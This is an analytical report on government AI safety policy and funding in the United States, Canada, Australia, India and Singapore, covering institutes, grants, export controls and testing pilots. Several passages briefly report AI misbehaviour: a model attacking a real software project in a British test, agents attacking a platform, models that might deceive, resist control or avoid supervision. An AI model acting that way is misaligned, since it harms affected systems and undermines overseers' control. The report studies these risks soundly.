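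The centre has continued to study how AI goes wrong since it was renamed. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and test AI agents. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices cover agents doing long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Britain's July test, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, was a case of this kind. A NIST report the next month, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), included harm from an AI system's "unintended actions" as well as from attacks and misuse. Harm from unintended actions is closer to loss of control than anything in the six tasks.

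### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

The centre's guidance and its agreements with developers are voluntary, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could take a model off the market.

At the start of the month, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which told officials to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

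NIST has only a small part in this. The agencies in charge must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that the order gave the review of models to the security establishment rather than the civilian office that had been evaluating them. It also reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. Twelve days later, he signed the version with the shorter period.

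Officials wanted the order to get powerful models into use quickly as well as to have them tested. Trusted partners would get early access so they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July.

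Commentators on the right and left concluded that the voluntary scheme was no longer voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agreed and argued that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its competitor. The administration finished its framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress piece, noted in Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A records request produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little.

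### Can a security finding stop a deployment?

The Anthropic case shows that the American government can stop a deployment within days. It is weaker evidence that a security finding can lead the government to do so, because the reasons are disputed. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, which gave officials a real security concern. But the administration was also in a long quarrel with the company over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials weren't seriously alarmed by the model and wanted to hurt Anthropic. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action might have been legitimate, but thought the secrecy and the quarrel left little reason to trust the administration.

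Publishing a test result and a threshold would have helped settle the matter. If the rule barred developers from releasing a model that can break into a certain kind of system unaided, outsiders could ask whether Fable had done so and whether GPT-5.6 had faced the same test. A government can publish a threshold without revealing the details of an attack, which it can reasonably keep secret.

The centre's part in the withdrawal is unclear. It belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so a warning from its testers could easily have reached the officials responsible, but the Center for American Progress doesn't mention the centre in its account of the episode. None of the centre's six tasks gives it power over a release. It can warn a developer, advise a federal buyer or inform an agency that has legal authority. It can do even less about Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, because the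 developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model whatever the centre finds.

The June order's definition of a covered model also leaves out biological and chemical dangers, and the NSA's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The early-access scheme therefore wouldn't cover a model with mediocre hacking ability, even if one of the centre's uplift trials showed that it greatly helped novices to make a nerve agent. Officials would have to rely on export controls or an informal request to the developer.

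## Canada's AI for All strategy and Australia's national plan

Canada's government has set out the case for funding AI safety research to increase adoption more fully than the British or American governments have. Prime Minister Mark Carney and AI minister Evan Solomon launched Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and adds, "To use it, they need to trust it." It says trust begins with safety, because people and institutions won't adopt technologies they consider dangerous. On this view, government funding for safety builds trust, which leads more people to use AI and so increases prosperity.

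Whether safety research builds trust depends on what people "consider" dangerous, so research that customers never hear about may not increase trust. Trust also doesn't always lead to use, since a firm can trust a tool and have no need for it. The department reports that most firms without AI don't see how it would improve what they sell. Its success stories are mainly about usefulness. One is a Toronto hospital's system that warns staff when patients are about to get worse. A study found 26% fewer unexpected deaths on the ward after staff switched it on. A manager at another hospital would want to know that the system was safe, but would probably buy it because of the drop in deaths.

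### The 60 percent target

The Canadian government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The 12% figure comes from Statistics Canada and covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Statistics Canada also found that 14.5% of businesses planned to do so over the following year.

Those two figures allow a rough estimate of what might happen without a strategy. If the share rose by 2.5 percentage points every year, it would reach about 35% by mid-2034. But if it kept growing in the same proportion, by about 21% a year, it would pass the target:

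12% × (14.5 / 12)^9 ≈ 66%

Growth usually slows as fewer firms are left to adopt AI, so 66% is probably too high. But the range is wide enough that Canada could reach 60% even if the strategy had no effect, or miss it even if the strategy helped a great deal. To learn how much adoption the strategy caused, officials would need to compare, for example, regions that received a programme early with regions that received it late.

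Officials would also need to keep the definition of adoption fixed. The 12% figure covers firms that use AI to produce goods or services, while the department's 2034 goal is for 60% of businesses to have "adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI. If officials counted an owner who drafts emails with a chatbot, the adoption rate would already be most of the way to 60%.

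### The safety measures

The strategy's main commitments on AI safety are:

- C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so that it can track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models
- a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products
- renewed funding for the AI programme of the Standards Council of Canada, which supports testing and certification based on common standards
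- work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats
- work on transparency, including watermarks that identify AI-generated content

The government also promised new privacy and online safety laws. It said it would support research on Canadian AI models "built with safety at their core", and named LawZero as an example of Canadian work at the frontier. LawZero is the non-profit whose Scientist AI the Alignment Project also funds.

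The certification programme and the standards work fit the adoption rationale best, because they produce something buyers can see. The work with frontier companies fits the security rationale, because a power company's customers need protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks whether or not they trust AI.

The department described the certification scheme in one sentence and didn't explain who would test products, what a product would have to do to pass, or whether a company could sell one without a certificate. Canada's institute was already paying for research on some of these questions. In March 2026 it funded economists and computer scientists at the University of British Columbia to work out how to certify AI for particular professional roles in fields such as health care and finance.

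That project includes a test of "economic rationality", or roughly whether a system's choices are consistent. An AI financial adviser might recommend fund A over fund B, B over C, and then C over A. At least one of those recommendations must be bad for a client whose circumstances haven't changed, and an examiner can tell this without knowing which fund is best. The researchers also plan to study how certified systems behave when they deal with each other. Ministers announced the national scheme about ten weeks after the grant, so they can't have waited for the results.

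The government could also have a conflict of interest. It plans a C$500 million fund that can buy shares in promising Canadian AI firms, and it wants to be an early customer of such firms and help them export. It describes Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, as part of the country's frontier capability. If the institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, ministers who had promised transparent evaluations would have to publish the finding while promoting the company abroad.

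### Is the C$50 million new?

The figure may include money that had already been announced, as governments sometimes announce the same money twice and the institute already had C$50 million. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) reported the first promise in April 2024, and *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) confirmed that November that the institute would have "an initial budget of $50 million over five years".

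The second C$50 million is almost certainly additional, which would bring the institute's total funding to C$100 million. The department wrote that it would invest the money to "expand" the institute, and when it counted older money elsewhere in the strategy, it usually named the earlier budget. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* also included the institute among existing programmes that would get a top-up. The strategy gives no period for the new money, so it's unclear how much the annual budget will rise.

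The Globe and Mail's report, reproduced in CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), put new spending in the whole package at more than C$2.3 billion. The institute's share is therefore at most:

50 / 2,300 ≈ 2.2%

In 2024, the government of a different prime minister gave AI safety research nearly the same share, 2.1% of a C$2.4 billion package.

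The 2.2% leaves out certification and standards, for which the department published no amounts, and laws can protect people without costing the treasury much. Computing power also costs more than research grants, so equal sums would be unlikely anyway. Even so, the department called low trust and low AI literacy "the binding constraints" on confident use of AI. If officials thought safety was the way to relieve one of those constraints, they might have given it more than a fourteenth of the C$700 million they set aside to subsidise firms' computing. Canada's three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, will get C$130 million just for turning research into companies.

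### What Canada's institute has funded

The institute divides its research into two streams. The National Research Council, a government body, runs one stream of projects that the government chooses, such as cybersecurity research and joint work with safety institutes abroad. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds research worldwide, runs the other stream independently with C$27 million, more than half of the institute's original budget.

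CIFAR announced 24 projects in four groups between June 2025 and March 2026. The first ten received C$100,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two larger "Solution Networks" followed, with C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). CIFAR then supported four projects in Britain's Alignment Project, with C$165,000 each for the first year, according to Brooks. The last eight projects draw on the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The table groups all 24 by research area, although several would fit in more than one row.

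| Research area | Projects | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and training | 6 | Debate between AI agents about social norms; letting communities steer a model; teaching models about social institutions; guarantees for groups of agents; corrective training; how AI learns from simulated physics data |
| Misinformation and persuasion | 5 | Foreign influence campaigns; fake evidence in court; correcting false beliefs in English and French; how repeated chats with AI affect political views; biased AI advice in public consultations |
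| Bias, privacy and social effects | 4 | Bias against dialects; private data and explicit images in image generators; Indigenous oversight of AI; false empathy in health care |
| Control of AI agents | 3 | Automated chemistry laboratories; coding assistants; rules that limit what agents do |
| Evaluation and assurance | 3 | Very rare failures; safety of AI in robots, coding and self-driving cars; certification for professional roles |
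| Robustness | 2 | Automated attacks on language models; false information planted in the databases behind search tools |
| Interpretability | 1 | Hidden reasons behind a language model's answers |

The four Alignment Project grants, three in the first row and the one on rare failures, account for about a sixth of the projects and a similar share of the money. The 24 grants total a little over C$4 million, or about 15% of what CIFAR has to spend. The programme has several years left and pays for more than these grants. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) also highlighted a Montreal studio working on the risks of companion chatbots and a Toronto study of 11 leading AI models. But CIFAR had announced grants for only a small part of the first C$50 million when ministers promised the second.

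### Grants wider than the stated reason

If the government funded safety research only to persuade more people to use AI, most of the grants would go to research on products that customers hesitate to buy. Perhaps seven of the 24 do. The project on coding assistants begins by asking software engineers what they need to stay in control. Another, led by Sheila McIlraith in Toronto, aims to derive readable rules for AI agents, for example from a company's training manual. An employer could then check an agent against the rules its human staff already follow.

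The rest go beyond the adoption rationale, either by addressing frontier risk or by protecting people who never chose to use AI. The frontier work includes alignment research that would matter most for systems more capable than today's. As for people who don't use AI, a trustworthy chatbot doesn't help a defendant convicted because of a faked recording, but a tool that detects foreign influence campaigns protects even voters who avoid AI.

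Timing explains much of the mismatch, because CIFAR announced all 24 projects before the strategy came out. The projects match the reasons ministers gave in 2024 much more closely than they match the strategy. That year, the Government of Canada warned of disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, and promised to build trust. Its *Grants and Contributions* record of CIFAR's funding lists expected results such as useful knowledge for policymakers and skilled researchers who stay in Canada, neither of which requires more firms to adopt AI.

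The programme's two directors do believe in the adoption argument. In a webinar reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), Catherine Régis said that people wouldn't adopt AI unless they believed it was safe. Nicolas Papernot called safety a "prerequisite". They planned to begin with known and emerging harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, and to leave existential risk for later. The scope has since widened, or at least become more explicit. CIFAR now commits the programme to addressing both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI, and by January 2026 Davidson included loss of human control among its subjects.

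Yoshua Bengio's grant shows how one project can serve both reasons. A language model asked why it refused a loan will usually give one fluent explanation, which may not be the real one. Bengio wants to use generative flow networks, which learn to produce many candidate answers, each with a probability proportional to its score:

P(explanation) = score of that explanation / total score of all explanations

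If three explanations scored 6, 3 and 1, the system would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A reviewer would see that the second explanation was also quite plausible and wouldn't settle on the first too early. But if the system gives high scores to convincing stories, it will mostly produce convincing stories. Bengio hopes to turn this work into a monitor for AI agents, which a bank could use to satisfy its customers and a frontier developer could use to look for signs of deception.

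### When more trust is a bad result

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has a grant to study how people can trust AI too much, a problem the strategy barely addresses. Chatbots can sound caring, which may help patients but may also lead them to accept poor advice. Inzlicht plans large experiments that use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice of any kind.

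In an invented example, patients who read advice in a neutral tone accept 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad. Patients who read the same advice in a warm tone accept 95% of the good and 50% of the bad. The theory measures their ability to tell the two apart as:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is about 1.7 for the neutral tone and 1.6 for the warm one. The patients' judgement is no better with the warm tone, and they follow half of the bad advice instead of a fifth. An official who measured only trust or use would still record a success, because patients accept more of the advice overall.

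A finding like this would be a reason to make some products less appealing. Inzlicht intends to help design "circuit breakers" for regulators, so a bad result could lead to restrictions. The institute can't impose them itself because it has no regulatory authority. The bill that was supposed to accompany it, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when then prime minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

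### Critics of the safeguards

Opposition politicians criticized the strategy on the day it appeared. Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, called it "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails", according to the report that CFA reproduced. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservatives' co-deputy leader, said Canadians expected "real answers" on safety and privacy. The government had proposed no new AI regulation beyond the privacy and online harms bills it had long intended to introduce.

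Helen Hayes, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, agreed that Canadians don't trust AI, but objected that the government was treating this as a lack of education: "Literacy is not a substitute for safety." Students can learn how chatbots work without learning whether anyone has tested a particular chatbot for harm. Vass Bednar, who runs a policy institute, thought the government was mostly interested in adoption "and then worrying about the tough stuff later".

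The defence of the strategy is that it is a plan, and laws take longer. In July, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada opened a two-month consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), which asked about tracking serious AI incidents and the activity of AI agents. Both could support real safeguards. The Government of Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 budget, listed stronger privacy protections among the actions ministers had already taken. Those protections address part of Lantsman's complaint, but privacy law does little about a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

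Ministers responded more forcefully on frontier risk in September, after new warnings that AI could endanger humanity caused alarm worldwide. Solomon talked to other G7 governments about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The board has no legal power over its members, so a new body modelled closely on it could issue warnings about a model but couldn't keep it off the market.

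On 21 September Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations. Three weeks later Canada and Britain renewed their agreement on AI security, committing to regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and risks and to sharing sensitive reports through intelligence channels (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In November Solomon told an interviewer, "Our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026).

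In June, ministers presented safety mainly as a way to get Canadians to use AI. By the autumn they were presenting it as a goal in itself, but so far they have pursued it mostly through diplomacy, and the international board is still a proposal.

### Australia's separate goal

Australia's government had treated safety as a goal in its own right from the start. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, aims to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe. Ministers still hope that safer AI will win public confidence, but that isn't their only reason for protecting people. If a study showed that safety research had no effect on how many firms use AI, a Canadian finance minister could fairly ask what the C$50 million for Canada's AI safety institute was for, while an Australian minister could still justify the spending as a way to keep people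 safe.

Australia's plan treats safety as a separate goal, but in it the government dropped the ten mandatory guardrails it had proposed in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings. These included testing, human oversight and records that outsiders could check. The government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead. There is a reasonable case for this, since laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination already apply to companies that use AI, and new rules could duplicate them. But regulators often use those laws only after somebody has been harmed, whereas the guardrails would have required companies to look for problems beforehand.

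The plan's main new safety body is an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, far less than the £240 million pledged to Britain's. Like Canada's institute, it is not backed by a general AI law, so if it finds a dangerous model, it will have to persuade the developer or a regulator with the right powers to act.

With a budget of that size, it makes sense to share the work. In 2026 the Australian institute joined the coalition behind Britain's Alignment Project. It is also working with Canada's institute to share expertise in evaluation, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Australia and Canada both support the same alignment fund, even though safety is a goal in itself in one government's plan and a step towards adoption in the other's.

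## Safety projects funded by India and Singapore

India and Singapore give nearly the same reason for funding AI safety work, which is that people will use AI more if they can trust it. India mostly pays universities to build tools against problems such as bias, privacy leaks and deepfakes, while Singapore mostly helps companies test AI products already in use.

### India's reason for funding safety

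India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) warned in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) that societal and systemic risks might "impede AI adoption" without robust trust and safety measures. It gave this as the reason for creating an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems.

MeitY's argument differs slightly from Canada's. Canadian ministers wrote about technologies that people consider dangerous, while MeitY was concerned that actual harm would discourage people from using AI. By MeitY's reasoning, a project that prevents harm can help adoption even if no customer ever hears of it.

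The guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras", which a drafting committee based on a report for India's central bank, according to the law firm JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). The first is trust, and the third is "Innovation over Restraint". The official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", other things being equal. A researcher who found that a chatbot gave women worse advice could appeal to another sutra, on fairness, but one who found a small chance of a disaster would have a harder time arguing for caution, because the third sutra favours going ahead.

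The committee did consider frontier risk. It listed loss of control among the dangers of AI and recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

### India's 13 projects

Safe and Trusted AI is one of seven parts of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. The government chose eight projects that October. The business news site Inc42 reported that they were selected from 2,000 proposals. The junior minister Jitin Prasada named the eight in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. A year later, the government picked five more from over 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

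The table sorts all 13 by their main subject, judging from their titles and official themes. TEC is the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre.

| Subject | Round | Project | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | Synthetic data and methods to reduce bias in datasets and machine learning | IIT Roorkee |
| Bias | 1 | Reducing bias in health care systems | NIT Raipur |
| Bias | 2 | Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
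| Privacy | 1 | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| Privacy | 1 | Robust privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC |
| Privacy | 1 | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Deepfake detection | 2 | Saakshya, a system of several AI agents | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Deepfake detection | 2 | AI Vishleshak, for fake recordings and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic services |
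| Deepfake detection | 2 | Detecting fake voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |
| Auditing | 1 | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi, TEC |
| Auditing | 1 | ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory audits | Civic Data Labs |
| Auditing | 1 | Track-LLM, for assessing language models' transparency and risks | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC |
| Security testing | 2 | Anvil, for penetration testing of language models | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |
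| Frontier risk | – | None | – |

Neither official list gives the size of each grant, but the total can't be large. Safe and Trusted AI has ₹20.46 crore for five years, a crore being ten million:

20.46 / 10,371.92 ≈ 0.2% of the Mission's budget

India's safety allocation is a little under £2 million at the December 2024 exchange rate, about twice the largest grant that Britain's Alignment Project offered. If all of it went to the 13 projects, they would receive an average of about ₹1.6 crore (£150,000) each. India allocated 223 times as much to computing power. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gave the same safety allocation in March 2026.

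The small safety budget doesn't seem to result from a general shortage of money. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the whole Mission in 2025–26 and later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). That ₹1,200 crore cut is nearly 59 times the five-year safety allocation. Money left unspent in one part of the Mission isn't automatically available to another, but ministers could easily have planned for more safety research.

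### What the Indian tools would do

IIT Jodhpur's work on machine unlearning comes closest to frontier risk, since it deals with general-purpose generative models. A model trained on hospital records may reproduce some of them. Deleting the records doesn't help, because training has already changed the model. Retraining it from scratch is expensive, so unlearning methods try to make the existing model behave as if it had never seen the records.

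A researcher can check this on a small model by comparing it with one that really was retrained without them:

remaining memory = share of records the altered model completes − share the retrained model completes

Suppose the original model can complete 60 of 100 patient records and the retrained model can complete 3. If the altered model completes 5, the method has removed nearly everything. If it completes 30, the patients' privacy is still at risk. The same technique might one day remove knowledge about making pathogens, but the government listed the project under responsible AI and gave no sign that this was the aim.

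The value of a deepfake detector depends heavily on where people use it. For example, a detector might catch 95% of fake voices and wrongly flag 2% of real ones. If a phone company ran it on 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, it would get 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Only about one alarm in 22 would be correct, and customers would soon ignore them. In a police laboratory where half of the suspicious recordings are fake, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. IIT Kharagpur's real-time system is therefore harder to make reliable than the system from IIT Mandi, whose partner is a forensic service.

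Like the Canadian work on faked court evidence, these detectors protect people whether or not they use AI. The argument that they also increase adoption depends on MeitY's broader claim that widespread harm turns people against AI in general.

The agriculture project has a more direct link, because farmers are the intended users. In Hindi, verb endings often reveal the speaker's gender. A tester could therefore ask a farming chatbot the same question twice and change only the endings, adapting the name-swapping test used on hiring tools. English has no such endings, so an English test would miss this kind of bias. The researchers plan to release benchmarks that others can use.

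### India's AI Safety Institute

In January 2025, India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, to be organised on a "hub and spoke" model. Universities and companies would join the hub and take up Safe and Trusted AI projects, according to *India Takes the Lead* (2025) by IndiaAI, which runs the Mission. When inviting partners, IndiaAI said the institute's purpose includes research on AI safety "relevant to the developing world".

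It is unclear how much of the institute exists. MeitY wrote in November 2025 that the Mission had already set it up. But in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said the number of projects would rise after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A year after the second round, there were still 13 projects. The government may have meant in 2025 that the network was operating and the legal formalities would follow.

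### Singapore's account of trust

Singapore's National AI Strategy, published in December 2023, aims for people and businesses to use AI with confidence, discernment and trust. Discernment is important because it sometimes leads customers to decide against using a product. Singapore has tried to support that judgement mostly by giving companies ways to test the AI they build and buy.

Singapore's best-known AI testing tool is AI Verify, launched in 2022 by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A company that uses AI Verify answers questions about how it developed and manages an AI system, and provides supporting documents. It also runs software that tests the system's fairness, explainability and robustness. The company receives a report, but not a pass or fail grade. It usually assesses itself, so a buyer has to trust that it answered honestly and chose suitable test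 data.

IMDA later made the software open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop it with industry. The original technical tests suited programs that sort things into categories or predict a number. They were much less useful for chatbots, which can give many correct answers to the same question, so the foundation also offers a separate toolkit for generative AI.

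### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test generative AI products in practice. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed such products with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. More than 100 people from Singapore and eight other places took part, and the products came from ten industries.

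The organisers concentrated on whole applications because most existing work dealt with the safety of the models inside them. An application has more ways to fail. A hospital's assistant might have to find the right patient record, summarise it, and put the summary in the right file. If it succeeds at those steps 97%, 98% and 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, then:

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 94%

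About one job in 17 will go wrong, although a test of the model's summaries alone would have found only one error in 50.

The AI Verify Foundation also found that the right test depends heavily on the setting, since a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service desk. Testers therefore can't rely on the same standard set of questions to reveal the failures that matter for every client. Someone who knows the work has to decide which mistakes would be serious.

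*Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that human experts were needed at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This makes good testing expensive. A company can use a second AI model to grade thousands of answers, but a person then has to check the grading. Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation, which wants companies to use more AI, told reporters, "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust".

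One aim of the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* was to show how outside testing could "enable adoption at scale", the organisers wrote on its page. But the 17 organisations had already deployed their products, so the pilot couldn't show that testing had persuaded them to do so. Testing could help them find what to fix and perhaps give them the confidence to use the products more widely.

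The pilot's successor, a "sandbox" that opened in July 2025, also accepts companies that are building products. It aims to reduce barriers to adoption and help the testing industry grow. It was still running in May 2026, when officials updated its entry in the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). If the organisers recorded which products companies launched, delayed or abandoned after testing, they would learn much more about adoption than they could from the pilot.

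IMDA also turned the lessons into a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks covered by the consultation version: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks. The last two overlap with India's projects on privacy and security testing. But none of India's 13 project titles mentions made-up answers, which are an obvious worry for a business, and Singapore's four risks don't include deepfakes made by strangers.

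### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also helped set a research agenda that goes far beyond product testing. In April 2025 its government hosted a conference of AI safety researchers from the United States, China and other countries. The conference produced the 2025 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published its successor in 2026.

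The 2025 agenda opens with the adoption rationale. A trusted ecosystem, its contributors argued, would help people embrace AI with confidence and leave as much room as possible for innovation while avoiding a backlash. They then divided the research into three areas:

- **Assessment:** measuring how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm could be, including tests for dangerous abilities and for loss of control
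- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong, including with powerful systems that might resist

The three areas are meant to be layers of defence, so that monitoring can catch a fault that developers and testers missed. Fear of a backlash can justify even the research on loss of control. But scientists from many countries wrote the agenda, so it is much better evidence of what they thought important than of what Singapore would pay for.

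Most of the work that Singapore has described publicly is on assessment. In November 2024, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its American and British counterparts led a trial of how several countries could test one model together, described in the institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The AI Verify Foundation has since worked with the National University of Singapore and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, on a Chinese version of the AILuminate safety benchmark, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems*. A Chinese version is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Chinese.

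None of these projects focuses mainly on loss of control. The closest thing to a general research budget is the S$50 million that Singapore committed in 2022 to the Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that later became the country's AI Safety Institute. That commitment came three years before the consensus and also covered subjects such as privacy technology, so it doesn't show how much Singapore has spent on the agenda. Singapore did pay to bring together researchers whose governments often distrust each other, and other countries can use the result.

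In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of digital policy, warned that AI agents could malfunction and weaken human oversight. Product testing can address part of this concern. For example, a tester can check whether a company's agent asks for permission before it makes a payment, but this gives little evidence about whether a much more capable model would try to avoid supervision.

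### Why the spending differs

India and Singapore give almost the same reason for funding safety research, which is to increase adoption, so that reason can't explain why they fund different things. It also doesn't fully explain the lack of frontier work, because Canada gives this reason too, yet its institute supports four alignment and evaluation projects through Britain's fund.

Local needs explain more about which safety projects India and Singapore fund. In the call for its second round, India asked for tools suited to the country's "social, cultural, linguistic, and economic diversity", according to IndiaAI. Foreign companies have little reason to check how a chatbot advises women farmers in Hindi. Singapore is a small country and a business centre, and it wants a testing industry that can serve clients from many countries. British ministers have the same ambition for Britain.

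These needs also reflect political choices. Nidhi Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the AI summits began at Bletchley with the existential risks of frontier AI and had turned to AI's practical effects by the time India hosted in February 2026. Indian ministers could have chosen to pursue both existential risks and practical effects.

A lack of researchers is a weaker explanation for India. The first round had 250 proposals per award, compared with about 13 applications per award in the Alignment Project. The applicants weren't necessarily able to do alignment research, but India's leading technical universities surely have mathematicians and computer scientists who could do some of it. Officials also set the themes before researchers applied, and a good proposal on loss of control would have been hard to fit under deepfake detection or bias.

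Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". The reason could equally be very low government spending or limited capacity, though Singapore, with about six million people, has helped to produce a benchmark. Vatsa's university leads two of the 13 projects, so it has benefited from the programme and would benefit again if the programme grew.

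Access to frontier models matters for some safety work. Neither India nor Singapore has a leading frontier developer, and a government can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. But researchers can study Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and a mathematician working on how a weak judge could supervise a stronger AI system may not need a model. Lack of access can therefore explain the absence of secret tests before release, but not the absence of alignment theory.

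Officials in both countries therefore most likely wrote their programmes around problems that local people and firms already had. If so, the pattern could change as frontier models cause more trouble, and India shows signs of this. In September 2026 ministry sources were still contrasting India's focus on applications with other countries' worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). Two weeks later Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails.

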